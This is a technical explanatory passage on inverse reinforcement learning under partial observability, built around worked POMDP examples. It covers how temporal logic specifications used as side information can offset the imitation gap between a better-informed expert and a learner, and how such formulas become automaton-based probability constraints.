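# Temporal logic specifications as side information for learning under partial observability

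## Background: partial observability, learning from demonstrations and temporal logic

In learning from demonstrations, a machine learns a skill from recordings of an expert rather than from hand-written rules or rewards. Most of these methods assume that the learner can observe everything the expert could, but this is often false for robots. For example, a person steering a vehicle by eye can see a ditch ahead, while the vehicle's sensors may cover only a few metres. Copying the driver can then fail because the driver's choices depended on information the learner lacks.

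One remedy is to give the learner side information, meaning knowledge beyond the demonstrations, before it starts learning. This can be a specification, a temporal logic formula that states what must or must not happen during a run, such as "do not be detected until you reach the exit". Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) combined specifications and demonstrations in one learning algorithm for agents with partial observations in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*. Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023) developed the algorithm further in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* and tested it on a simulated ground robot. Their work draws on the theory of planning under uncertainty, inverse reinforcement learning, and temporal logic, which computer scientists use to verify programs.

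### A world that the agent cannot fully observe

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that makes a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. At each step, the agent knows the current state and picks an action, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on that state and action. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state and receives only an observation that depends on it. The underlying MDP of a POMDP is the same decision problem with the state fully visible.

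*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates the model with a grid whose states are four cells in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, with a goal in cell 3. The actions are EAST and WEST. The transition probabilities are 0.9 for moving in the chosen direction and 0.1 for moving the opposite way, and an agent that runs into a wall stays where it is. The agent observes "goal" in cell 3 and "blank" in the other three cells. The observation probabilities here are all 0 or 1, but the model also allows a faulty sensor that sometimes reports "goal" in cell 2.

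The last two components of the POMDP are a reward function and a discount factor. The reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state, such as 1 in the goal cell and 0 elsewhere. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward after t steps has weight γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 after five steps is worth about 0.59 at the start. The agent aims to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards.

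Since the agent cannot observe its state, it keeps a belief, the probability it assigns to each hidden state given its past observations and actions. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

b′(s′) = O(z | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) ÷ Pr(z | a, b)

P stands for the transition probabilities and O for the observation probabilities. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new belief sum to 1.

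Suppose the agent starts in one of the three blank cells with equal probability, so that its belief is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333), and moves EAST. The sum in the formula gives the predicted probability of each cell before the agent makes its next observation. Cell 1 gets 0.1 × 0.333 from a failed move in cell 1 and the same amount from a failed move in cell 2, for a total of 0.067. Cell 2 gets 0.9 × 0.333 = 0.3, cell 4 also gets 0.3, and the goal, cell 3, gets the remaining 0.333. The agent then observes "blank", which rules out cell 3. Dividing the other probabilities by their sum, 0.667, gives (0.1, 0.45, 0, 0.45). After a second EAST and a second "blank", the belief is (0.1, 0.164, 0, 0.736), so the agent is fairly sure that it is in cell 4, at the eastern end and past the goal.

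### Memory, and how to do without it

The corridor also shows why the best action can depend on the history. The agent should go east in cells 1 and 2 and west in cell 4, yet all three look alike. An agent that reacts only to the current observation and always goes EAST needs about 4.5 steps on average to reach the goal, because from cell 4 it gets there only when a move fails. Randomness helps, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out for such agents in general. The best fixed mixture chooses EAST about 78 percent of the time and lowers the average to 2.9 steps. An agent that uses memory to repeat the cycle EAST, EAST, WEST until it observes the goal needs only about 2.35 steps.

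That cycle is a small finite-state controller, a policy with a fixed number of memory states. In the definition that Djeumou and colleagues use, a controller has an initial memory state and two functions. The first takes the current memory state and observation and returns a probability for each action. The second takes the memory state, the observation and the chosen action and returns a probability for each next memory state. The corridor controller has three memory states, one for each move of the cycle. A controller with a single memory state is memoryless and can be written as a table σ(a | z), the probability of action a given only observation z.

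How much memory an agent needs depends on the quality of its observations. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent in front of two doors, one with a tiger behind it and one with a reward. Opening the right door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1 and indicates the correct side 85 percent of the time. The best policy is to listen until one side has been indicated two more times than the other, at which point the agent's belief in that side is about 97 percent. If listening is only 65 percent accurate, the difference has to be five, so the controller needs more memory. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017) note in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* that in general an optimal policy may need infinite memory, and that no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy reaches a goal safely with more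 than a given probability. Fixing the number of memory states makes the problem decidable, though still hard.

Junges and colleagues also give a construction that moves memory from the policy into the model. They build a product POMDP in which each state pairs an original state with one of k memory states, each observation pairs an original observation with a memory state, and each action selects both a move and the next memory state. With three memory states, the corridor becomes a POMDP with 12 states, 6 observations and 6 actions. A memoryless policy on this product behaves exactly like a three-state controller on the original. For example, on "blank, memory 1" it chooses "EAST, go to memory 2", and so on round the cycle. The construction works only if the controller is defined so that its memory update can depend on the chosen action. Djeumou and colleagues rely on this equivalence throughout.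 Their algorithm computes only memoryless policies, so they give the learner memory by running the algorithm on a larger product POMDP.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

So far the reward function was part of the model. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function, and a policy that fits it, from demonstrations. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, use a spoken dialogue system to explain why this is useful in practice. Its designers can estimate transition and observation probabilities by counting events in recorded conversations, but the recordings don't show how to balance the reward for a successful dialogue against the penalties for a failed one and for asking another question. Experts usually tune that balance by hand until the system behaves acceptably.

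The usual simplification is to write the reward as a weighted sum of features, R(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a). The designer chooses the features φ, such as "on the road" or "at the goal", and the learner has to find the weights θ. A policy's expected features are the discounted sums of each feature that it accumulates, on average, over a run. The policy's expected return is the sum of these expected features, weighted by θ. So a learner whose expected features match the expert's has the same expected return as the expert under every choice of weights, including the unknown true ones. But if the expert also cared about something that no feature measures, the learner can match every expected feature and still do worse than the expert on that.

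The expert's side of the comparison is an average over the demonstrations. In a POMDP, the recordings contain observations and actions but no states, so Djeumou and colleagues weight each state by its belief. For example, one recording from the corridor has two EAST moves and three blank views. If a feature equals 1 in cell 4 and γ = 0.9, this recording contributes 0.333 + 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.81 × 0.736, or about 1.33, to the expert's discounted visits to cell 4. The expert may have slipped from cell 2 to cell 1 and back without ever entering cell 4.

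Demonstrations do not single out one reward. Choi and Kim recall that infinitely many reward functions make any given expert optimal, and that R = 0 is always among them, since every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. In the corridor, a reward of 1 at the goal, a reward of 10 at the goal, and a penalty of 1 everywhere except at the goal all rank the policies in the same order. Matching features does not determine the policy either, because many policies can have the same feature averages. An algorithm therefore needs another criterion for choosing. One older method, which Choi and Kim adapt, prefers rewards under which the expert's actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. Djeumou and colleagues choose the policy with the greatest causal entropy, which measures how random a policy's actions are, given only what has happened so far.

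Many of these algorithms guess the weights, then repeatedly compute the best policy for the resulting reward, compare its features with the expert's, and adjust the weights. Computing the best policy is the forward problem. It is routine in an MDP, but in a POMDP it is the hard planning problem described above, and the algorithm has to solve it in every iteration.

### Reading a temporal logic formula

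Linear temporal logic (LTL), which goes back to work by Amir Pnueli in 1977, describes how a run unfolds over time. Its basic units are atomic propositions, statements such as *exit* ("the agent is at the exit") or *detected* that are true or false at each step. Formulas combine them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and two temporal operators, next and until; eventually and always are abbreviations. At a given step of a run they have these meanings:

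- X φ, "next φ": φ holds at the following step.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ": ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.
- F φ, "eventually φ": φ holds now or at some later step. It is short for "true until φ".
- G φ, "always φ": φ holds now and at every later step. It is short for ¬F¬φ, "it is not the case that eventually not φ".

In an example run of four steps, the agent walks unseen for two steps, reaches the exit at step 2, and runs into a guard at step 3.

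| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True propositions | none | none | *exit* | *detected* |
| F *exit* | true | true | true | false |
| G ¬*detected* | false | false | false | false |
| ¬*detected* U *exit* | true | true | true | false |

The value at step 0 tells us whether the whole run satisfies the formula. The run satisfies "eventually exit", violates "never detected", and satisfies "not detected until exit", because nobody detected the agent before it reached the exit. The last row is easiest to fill in from right to left, using a law from Katoen's (2019) lecture *Linear Temporal Logic*: φ U ψ holds at a step if ψ holds there, or if φ holds there and φ U ψ holds at the next step. Neither condition is met at step 3. The formula holds at step 2 because the agent is at the exit, and at steps 1 and 0 because nobody has detected the agent yet and the formula holds at the next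 step.

Standard LTL applies to runs that never end. Repeating the example's last step forever makes it such a run without changing the table. A variant, LTL on finite traces (LTLf), applies to runs that end. Because the last step of a finite run has no successor, *LTLf satisfiability checking* (2014) distinguishes a strong next, which requires a following step, from a weak next, which is always true at the last step.

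### Never failing, and actually arriving

G ¬*detected* is a safety property. *An introduction to model checking* summarizes safety as "nothing bad ever happens". A run that violates the property does so at a definite moment, and nothing that follows can repair the violation. F *exit* is a reachability property. A single visit to the exit satisfies it permanently, while an agent that has not arrived yet may still get there. A learner with only a safety specification can easily comply by staying still in a dark corner.

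"Do not be detected until you reach the exit" could belong to either kind, because the English does not specify whether the agent must ever reach the exit. In LTL, the choice of operator settles this. The strong until, U, requires arrival, and Randour warns in *Linear temporal logic* that it is not enough for φ to hold forever. The weak until, W, drops that requirement, and Katoen defines φ W ψ as (φ U ψ) or G φ. The agent in the dark corner, which is never detected and never exits, therefore satisfies ¬*detected* W *exit* but violates ¬*detected* U *exit*. The weak formula is a pure safety property, and the strong one is equivalent to the weak one together with F *exit*. On a finite recording, weak until also holds if φ lasts to the end, so a demonstration that stops before the exit can satisfy the weak formula but never the strong one. Both formulas allow the agent to be detected at the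 step when it arrives, because φ only has to hold before ψ does. Replacing *exit* with *exit* ∧ ¬*detected* rules this out.

Because actions have uncertain outcomes, even a good policy usually satisfies a specification only some of the time. A fixed policy σ determines a probability distribution over the runs of the POMDP M. The probability of satisfaction, Pr(φ) under σ on M, is the total probability of the runs that satisfy the formula φ. Djeumou and colleagues require this probability to be at least λ, the satisfaction threshold.

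Suppose cell 1 of the corridor contains a camera, the agent starts in cell 2 or cell 4 with equal probability, and the specification is ¬*camera* U *goal*. An agent that always goes EAST succeeds with probability 0.9 from cell 2 and with certainty from cell 4, or 0.95 overall. No policy does better, so λ = 0.97 would leave the learner with no solution. The controller that cycles through EAST, EAST, WEST also achieves 0.95, but from cell 4 it needs about three steps, while the always-EAST agent needs ten. The formula doesn't distinguish between these policies, so choosing one requires other information, such as the demonstrations. The agent can also violate the specification without noticing, because the truth of *camera* depends on the hidden state and cell 1 looks like any other blank cell.

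The requirement "never detected before reaching the exit" is awkward to put into the reward, because detection is bad before the exit and harmless afterwards, while a reward on single states has to assign the same number to both. Suppose the agent loses 5 points for each step in a guard's view. With little discounting, an agent that reaches the exit unseen and then spends ten steps in view scores worse than one that a guard spots once on the way, yet only the second agent breaks the rule. Djeumou and colleagues overstate the difficulty for this formula when they call it "tremendously difficult" to express such requirements with state-based rewards. If the run ends as soon as the agent is detected or reaches the exit, an undiscounted reward of 1 for arriving undetected makes the expected return equal to the probability of satisfying the formula. A designer can also add a bit to the state that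 records whether the agent has already been at the exit. But both repairs change the model, and for a task such as visiting several places in a fixed order, the designer has to work out by hand what the state must record.

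## The information gap between expert and learner, and what a specification adds

Suppose that Kaelbling and colleagues' two-door problem includes an expert who can see through the doors. A treasure lies behind one door and a trap behind the other, both arrangements are equally likely, and listening is still correct 85 percent of the time. The expert opens the treasure door at once and never listens. Half of the demonstrations show the left door opening and half the right, and the learner can't observe anything that distinguishes the two halves. A learner that copies the expert therefore opens a door at random and falls into the trap half the time.

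The information gap, which Djeumou and colleagues call information asymmetry, is the difference between what the expert knew when acting and what the learner can observe. Either side may have information the other lacks. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that a human expert often has richer senses than a robot, while a robot may record some things faster and more accurately. Some gaps are harmless. For example, a driver may see the colour of the parked cars, but a vehicle that cannot see it loses nothing because the colour doesn't affect how to steer. *IGDrivSim* (2024), a benchmark for autonomous driving, shows that imitation fails if the expert's policy is optimal given the expert's observations but not given the learner's, as with opening a door without listening.

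### Reading the demonstrations and acting on them

Djeumou and colleagues distinguish two difficulties for the learner. It sees only part of what happened in the demonstrations, so it struggles to infer what the expert wanted. Even if it knew the true reward, its best policy would differ from the expert's.

The two-door example shows how the inference can fail. The recording of a demonstration contains the action "open left" but not the position of the treasure, so the learner has to use its belief about that position instead. In Choi and Kim's problem, the expert acts on the same observations as the learner and therefore shares this belief, but an expert who sees more does not act on it. Before any listening, the belief assigns 0.5 to each arrangement of the doors. If one feature counts openings of the treasure's door and another counts openings of the trap's, the expert's belief-weighted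 averages are half a treasure and half a trap per run, although the expert never opened the trap's door. The random copier matches these averages exactly. It also has the greatest causal entropy among the policies that open a door at once, as the expert does. A learner can therefore match the features without error and still choose a door at random.

Suppose instead that the recording includes what was behind the open door. The averages are then one treasure and no traps, and the learner can infer the expert's goal. But no policy available to the learner can match those averages, because some risk of the trap remains even if the learner listens patiently. Djeumou and colleagues acknowledge that the matching condition may be infeasible for this reason, and their algorithm relaxes it.

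Even a learner that knows the reward may be wrong to copy the expert. In Kaelbling and colleagues' example, opening one door earns 10 and opening the other earns −100. The expert knows which door is which, so it opens the better one immediately. The learner doesn't know, and would earn −45 on average by opening a door immediately. It should listen first, but none of the demonstrations include listening.

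### What a copier learns from a better-informed expert

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, worked out what such a copier learns. Their "imitation gap" is the difference between the two policies that results when a student imitates a teacher with more information. If the student can represent any policy based on its own observations and training succeeds perfectly, its policy is

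π(a | o) = Σₛ Pr(s | o) · π_expert(a | s)

After observation o, the student does what the expert would do, averaged over all the states that look like o during training. At the start of the two-door problem, the average is half "open left" and half "open right". If the student then hears one free sound from the left, the average becomes 85 percent "open left" and 15 percent "open right", so the student finds the treasure with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. Always opening the left door after that sound would succeed with probability 0.85, so the student wastes part of the information it has.

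Averaging over the expert's actions also leaves out any option that a well-informed expert doesn't need. In an example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent faces four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a long code. Of the other three, one gives 2 and the others give −2, and their order changes from run to run. The expert knows which door gives 2 and opens it. A student that copies the expert picks one of the three at random and gets −0.67 on average, although it could get 1 by learning the code. Later training with rewards hardly helps, because the student first has to unlearn its habit and then find the code by chance.

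In *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020) measured such losses in two small grid worlds. Each action gives a reward of −2, reaching the goal gives 20 and hitting a hazard gives −100. In the first world, an agent has to get to the other side of a frozen lake with a patch of weak ice in a random place. The expert sees the patch and crosses the ice while avoiding it. The trainee cannot see the patch, so it averages over the expert's routes and walks straight across, for an average reward of −26.6. Walking around the lake would have given 4. In the second world, which resembles the two doors, the agent can take a detour to a button that reveals where the goal is. The trainee never presses it and gets −54, while pressing it would have given 2.

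According to the same paper, imitation is safe if the trainee can reproduce the expert's action probabilities exactly. Any divergence, however small, can make the reward arbitrarily low, because a rare wrong action may be the one that leads onto the weak ice. Warrington and colleagues call this condition a strong assumption that is unlikely to hold in practice.

Longer training or a larger network does not remove the loss. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026), a paper on choosing the next measurement, gives an upper limit on how often a student can agree with its teacher. The student reaches this limit by predicting the teacher's most likely action for each observation. For the two doors, the limit is 50 percent before the first sound and 85 percent after it, whatever the student's architecture. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM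 Reasoning* (2026) reports the same effect in language models. A model given the reference solution corrected 77 percent of failed attempts, against 37 percent for the same model without it. But a student trained on these corrections can only match their average over the possible references, and the rest of the training loss remains.

A proof in *PAST* (2026) gives an extreme example of this gap. The task is to write a string of T bits that are all equal. The student picks each bit at random and succeeds with probability 2¹⁻ᵀ, or about 0.2 percent for ten bits. The teacher knows the last bit of the student's attempt and recommends that bit at every position, so a string written by the teacher is always correct. From the student's side, however, the teacher recommends 0 and 1 equally often at every position. The student already picks bits this way, so it learns nothing from the teacher.

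### What memory and practice can recover

A learner that uses its past observations as well as its latest one may gather enough evidence during a run to work out what the expert knew from the start. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies when this works, in a setting where the learner can use the whole history and the hidden information, or context, stays fixed throughout a run.

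The main example is a row of levers, and one lever is correct in each run. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it, while the learner sees only unreliable feedback after each pull. Suppose there are five levers, the expert pulls the correct one 90 percent of the time, and the feedback is wrong 30 percent of the time. The learner pulls lever 1 at random and gets negative feedback. By Bayes' rule, the probability that lever 1 is correct falls from 0.2 to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 4 × 0.7), or about 0.10.

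A learner trained by behavioural cloning, which means predicting the expert's next action from recorded histories, reaches a different estimate. In its training data the expert made every pull, and the expert would rarely pull lever 1 unless it was correct. So the learner also multiplies in the expert's action probabilities, 0.9 if lever 1 is correct and 0.025 if another one is. After a random pull of lever 1 and a warning, it therefore puts the probability that lever 1 is correct at 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07), or 0.79. It pulls the lever again and counts that pull as further evidence. Swamy and colleagues call this latching, and in some settings their learner was still pulling the same lever after 2,000 steps. They saw a similar effect on a simulated running robot whose target speed only the expert knew, where adding five steps of history made behavioural cloning worse.

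Methods that let the learner act during training avoid the error, because the learner sees the results of its own actions. In DAgger, for instance, the learner acts and the expert supplies the action to take in each situation that arises. Swamy and colleagues prove that such methods match the expert's average reward per step in the long run if the history eventually reveals the context and the learner can recover from its early mistakes. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends the theory to hidden information that changes during a run.

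This guarantee is of little use in the two-door problem. Early mistakes hardly affect an average over an endless run, but nothing that happens later makes up for falling into the trap. Every pull of a lever also produces feedback, whereas the learner at the doors gets information only by listening. An expert who sees the treasure behind the left door would always tell the learner to open it, never to listen.

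Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, give a bound for cases where observations almost reveal the state. Their decodability error is 1 minus the probability of the most likely state, averaged over the histories the learner meets. When rewards are scaled so that a run earns at most 1, a learner that samples a state from its belief and acts as the expert would in that state loses at most twice the sum of these errors over the run. In the version of the two doors with one free sound, the error is 0.15 and the bound is 0.30. The actual loss is 1 − 0.745 = 0.255, so the bound is fairly tight here. Without the sound, the error is 0.5 and the bound is 1, which is already the largest possible loss.

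In Song and colleagues' experiments with simulated walking robots, copying a fully informed expert became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as they added noise to the motors. They also found that an expert trained with extra motor noise can be better to copy. They set aside problems in which the agent has to act to gather information, because such a bound requires some restriction of this kind. Avoiding guards whose positions the agent has to find out is a problem of the type they exclude.

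### Repairs that need a reward or a different expert

Researchers have proposed several ways to compensate for the gap. In Weihs and colleagues' method, the learner imitates the expert only where it can reproduce the expert's choice, and learns from rewards elsewhere. Warrington and colleagues repeatedly adjust the expert to improve the learner's reward, until the expert, like the learner, takes the long way around the lake. *RAIL* (2026) restricts the expert from the start to information that the learner can also recover.

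These repairs work well in a simulator, where the designer knows the reward and has trained the expert. They fit inverse reinforcement learning badly, because the reward is unknown and the expert may be a person who gave the demonstrations earlier and cannot repeat them with the learner's poorer observations. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) comes closer to this situation. Its method starts from demonstrations and a prior over the cost of exploring, which the designer must supply in advance because the demonstrations never contain the exploration that a less informed agent needs. A designer can also supply a specification in advance, and it requires no estimate of the cost of exploring.

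### The two doors with a specification

Suppose the designer adds the specification ¬*trap* U *treasure*, "no trap until the treasure", with a satisfaction threshold of 0.9. The run ends when a door opens. The table compares several policies, including some for the weaker formula G ¬*trap*, "never the trap".

| Policy | Average number of listens | Probability of ¬*trap* U *treasure* | Probability of G ¬*trap* |
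|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door at random | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Listen once, then open | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Listen until one side leads by two | 2.7 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Listen until one side leads by three | 4.2 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Listen for ever | no limit | 0 | 1 |

The numbers for a lead of two follow from taking the sounds in pairs. Both sounds in a pair indicate the treasure's side with probability 0.85² = 0.7225 and the trap's side with probability 0.15² = 0.0225. Otherwise they cancel out and the count is level again. A pair therefore produces a lead of two with probability 0.745, and the choice is then right with probability 0.7225 ÷ 0.745 = 0.97. Reaching that lead takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.745 = 1.34 pairs, or about 2.7 listens.

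The copier and the agent that listens once both fail the specification, as does every memoryless policy. A memoryless policy can listen many times, but it chooses a door based only on the last sound because it doesn't remember the earlier ones. Favoring one door helps when the treasure is there but hurts more when it isn't, so 0.85 is the limit. A controller with three memory states is enough for the lead of two, since it only has to remember whether the count is level, one ahead for the left, or one ahead for the right.

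The specification makes the learner listen, although no demonstration shows listening, and requires it to have some memory. Both requirements follow from the threshold and the model of the doors, even though the formula mentions neither. But the formula has to be the right one, since "never the trap" alone allows the agent to listen forever, like the agent in the dark corner.

### Where the idea came from

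*Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information* (Wen, Papusha and Topcu, 2017) uses the phrase "side information" and expresses that information in temporal logic. The paper addresses learning from too few demonstrations, where a policy that fits the demonstrations may break an obvious requirement in states the expert never visited. Its agent has full observability.

Wen and colleagues compared three learners on a 10 by 10 grid. The agent had to visit two green cells in either order and finish at a yellow cell without touching a red one. No demonstration covered the upper right corner. They wrote the task as a formula and translated it into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress, such as "has visited the first green cell but not the second". The first learner had only the demonstrations and some general features of the grid. It learned weights of the wrong sign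 for visiting green cells and avoiding red ones, because it could explain the demonstrations well enough by repeating them. The second also had the automaton's progress as part of its state. It did much better, but still poorly in the upper right. For the third, they added the probability of satisfying the formula to the objective, with a small weight. It completed the task with an average probability of 0.999 over all starting cells, and 0.962 from the worst of them.

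Papusha, Wen and Topcu (2018) and Memarian and colleagues (2020) continued this work, and Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020) also combined demonstrations with temporal logic, again for agents with full observation. Djeumou and colleagues extended the idea to POMDPs, where the formula has to make up for missing observations as well as missing demonstrations. In Wen and colleagues' grid, the agent can see that a cell is red, and the formula specifies what red means in places that the demonstrations miss. In a POMDP, the agent may be unable to see the red cell at all. The learner also needs more memory than an automaton's record of task progress. At the two doors, for example, it has to remember what it has heard.

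### What kind of information a specification is

A specification resembles several other things that a designer might add to a learning problem, and it helps to keep them apart.

The most familiar option is a reward term, which trades the requirement off against everything else in the reward. Suppose that the treasure adds 10 to the reward, the trap subtracts 10 and there is no discounting. If each listen subtracts 1, the best policy waits for a lead of two sounds and finds the treasure with probability 0.97. If each listen subtracts 3, the best policy opens after a single sound, and the probability drops to 0.85. The agent becomes less careful even though the penalty for the trap is unchanged. A constraint of 0.9 would stay in force in both cases. *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) uses formulas to rank the demonstrations by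 quality and to build a reward. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023), by the same researchers, derives from the formulas a measure that compares the learner with the demonstrators, and uses it to improve the inferred rewards. Wen and colleagues' version lies between a reward term and a constraint, because its extra term is the probability of satisfaction itself but the designer still has to choose a weight for it.

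A formula can also be the whole objective, so that the agent maximises the probability of satisfying it. At the two doors, such an agent would never open anything, because waiting for one side to lead by more sounds always raises the probability a little further. When the formula is side information with a threshold of 0.9, it sets a minimum probability and leaves the rest to the demonstrations. The expert never listens, so a learner that stays close to it should listen as little as the threshold allows. The learner can do this by randomising after the first sound, opening the door 58 percent of the time and otherwise listening until one side leads by two. It then satisfies the formula with probability 0.9 and listens 1.7 times on average.

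The formula need not describe the whole task. When Wen and colleagues deleted the requirement to avoid red cells, their learner still avoided most of them because the demonstrations avoided them. It did clearly worse only when it started close to the obstacles.

Privileged state input is information about the particular run, such as "the treasure is on the left this time". Many methods use it only during training. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) distinguishes between learning from an expert who has this information and giving it to the value function, the part of the learner that estimates future reward. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) compared the two in simulated robot tasks. Imitation by DAgger learned faster at first but levelled off below the method with a privileged value function. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning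 of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025), the additional input comes from the environment's state or from extra sensors that the robot has only during training. Someone has to provide such data for every training run, and the learner needs rewards to go with it. A specification is a single statement about all runs, so the designer can write it without knowing which side the treasure is on.

### Why a specification should help, and how far

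Djeumou and colleagues do not set out a formal argument that specifications reduce the effect of the gap, but one can be put together from their problem statement:

1. Demonstrations by a better-informed expert leave the learner with policies that look like good imitations but fail because of something it cannot see.
2. The formula refers to those hidden things. *Trap* is true or false in a state, whether or not the learner can observe it.
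3. The learner has a model of the POMDP, from which it can compute the probability that any given policy satisfies the formula.
4. Requiring that probability to be at least λ excludes imitations that fail too often.

If all four hold, the learner chooses among policies that are safer for an agent with its limited observations, and it may find useful behaviour that the expert never needed.

The learner relies on its model to evaluate a plan before acting. For "listen once, then open", it adds the probability of success in each case, 0.5 × 0.85 for a treasure on the left and 0.5 × 0.85 for one on the right. It can do this without knowing where the treasure is, but it must know that the two arrangements are equally likely and that listening is right 85 percent of the time. If the sensors are worse than the model assumes, the actual probability of success will be lower than the one the learner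 computed.

The learner listens because of its model and planning, and it would also listen if it had the true reward. The formula adds only the fact that traps are bad, but the information gap can remove that fact from the demonstrations. In the recordings without outcomes, the belief-weighted averages were half treasure and half trap, so nobody could tell from them which the expert wanted. The formula makes clear that it was the treasure. It is less useful when the recordings already make the expert's aim clear, although it still stops the learner from copying the expert's haste.

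A more serious objection is that the formula gives no information about the current state. Before the first sound, the learner's belief is 0.5 for each door, with or without the specification. The information gap, as defined above, is therefore unchanged, because the expert still knows where the treasure is and the learner does not. The specification instead reduces the harm that the gap does. Djeumou and colleagues' wording varies on this point. The 2021 problem statement says that side information "partially alleviates the information asymmetry", while the abstract says only that it may do so. The abstract of the 2023 version says that the algorithm reduces the asymmetry. The cautious wording fits the two-door example better, and experiments are needed to measure how much of the loss a specification recovers in practice.

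The specification cannot remove all of the loss. The expert never listens, but the learner still listens almost twice on average and opens the wrong door in up to one run out of ten. How much a stricter threshold can help depends on how accurate the sensors are. If listening is right 85 percent of the time, the learner can meet any threshold below 1, given enough memory and time to listen. If it is right only half the time, no policy can find the treasure with probability above 0.5, so none can meet a threshold of 0.9.

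## How a formula becomes a constraint on a policy

The requirement that a policy satisfy a formula with probability at least λ is useful only if the learner can compute that probability. The formula applies to a whole run, but a POMDP gives transition probabilities only for single steps. Djeumou and colleagues therefore use a standard technique from program verification. They translate the formula into an automaton that tracks a run's progress, combine the automaton with the POMDP, mark the states in which the formula is certain to hold, and compute the probability of reaching them.

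### From formula to automaton

An automaton for a formula has a finite number of states. At each step of a run, the propositions that are true at that step determine its next state. "No obstacle until the exit", or ¬*obstacle* U *exit*, needs three states:

- *Running* is the initial state. If the agent is at the exit, the automaton moves to *succeeded*. If the agent hits an obstacle anywhere else, it moves to *failed*. Otherwise it stays in *running*.
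- *Succeeded* has no way out, because nothing that happens after the arrival can undo it.
- *Failed* has no way out either, because a later arrival cannot undo the collision.

These moves follow from Katoen's law for "until". At the exit, nothing remains to be checked. At an obstacle away from the exit, the formula is already false. Otherwise, the original formula must still be checked from the next step on, so the automaton stays in *running*.

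A run satisfies the strong formula if the automaton reaches *succeeded*. The automaton for the weak formula, ¬*obstacle* W *exit*, has the same states and moves, but a run satisfies this formula as long as the automaton never reaches *failed*. The two formulas therefore differ only on runs that stay in *running* forever, like those of the agent in the dark corner.

For some formulas, no finite part of a run determines whether the run satisfies the formula. G F *A*, or "visit A again and again", is an example, because the agent can always stop visiting A later. The automaton for such a formula needs a rule about infinite runs. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) uses a parity condition, which gives each state a number called its priority. A run satisfies the formula if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Parity conditions can express every LTL formula.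 For the strong until, *succeeded* gets priority 2 and the other two states get priority 1.

### Combining the automaton with the POMDP

The product of the POMDP and the automaton has a state (s, q) for each state s of the POMDP and each state q of the automaton. Action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability P(s′ | s, a) if the automaton moves from q to q′ when the agent enters s′, and with probability 0 otherwise. The automaton also makes a transition for the agent's initial state, so an agent that starts at the exit starts in *succeeded*.

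This product differs from the one that gives the learner memory because the agent chooses its next memory state and always knows the current one, but it does not choose the automaton's state and may not know it. A learner that needs both memory and a formula uses both products. For the corridor, this gives 36 combinations of four cells, three memory states and three automaton states.

Often, most of these combinations are irrelevant because the agent cannot reach them. Suppose the corridor has a camera in cell 1 and the specification is ¬*camera* U *goal*. An agent with no memory starts in cell 2 or cell 4. If the run ends at success or failure, the agent can reach only four product states: cell 2 and cell 4 while running, cell 3 after success, and cell 1 after failure. Going EAST from cell 2 leads to success with probability 0.9 and to failure with probability 0.1. Going EAST from cell 4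 leaves the agent there with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to success.

### Choosing the target states

The next step is to find the set T of target states. For an "until" formula, T contains the product states in which the automaton has reached *succeeded*. For a safety formula such as "never the trap", T can contain the states from which the agent can no longer reach a trap, for instance because the run has ended safely.

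Djeumou and colleagues define T as the states that satisfy the formula with probability 1. They compute these states before learning starts, with algorithms that examine only which transitions are possible. In a POMDP, "with probability 1" has to mean that the formula is satisfied with probability 1 whatever the agent does next. If T instead contained every state from which a fully informed agent could be sure to succeed, it would include the state "treasure on the left" in the two-door example, because an agent that knew where the treasure was would open the left door. The learner would then start inside T, and the computed probability would be 1 even for a policy that opens a door at random.

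Under this strict reading, a single set T computed in advance is exact for tasks with an end, such as "until" and "eventually", where success is permanent. It is not exact for "visit A again and again", because no state guarantees success if the agent is free to stop. Whether a run satisfies that formula depends on what the policy does in the long run, so the calculation has to find the groups of states in which each policy's runs end up.

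### The probability as a sum of visits

Djeumou and colleagues compute the probability of reaching T from visitation counts. Let μ(s) be the expected number of visits to product state s without discounting, and ν(s, a) the expected number of times the agent takes action a there. The counts satisfy

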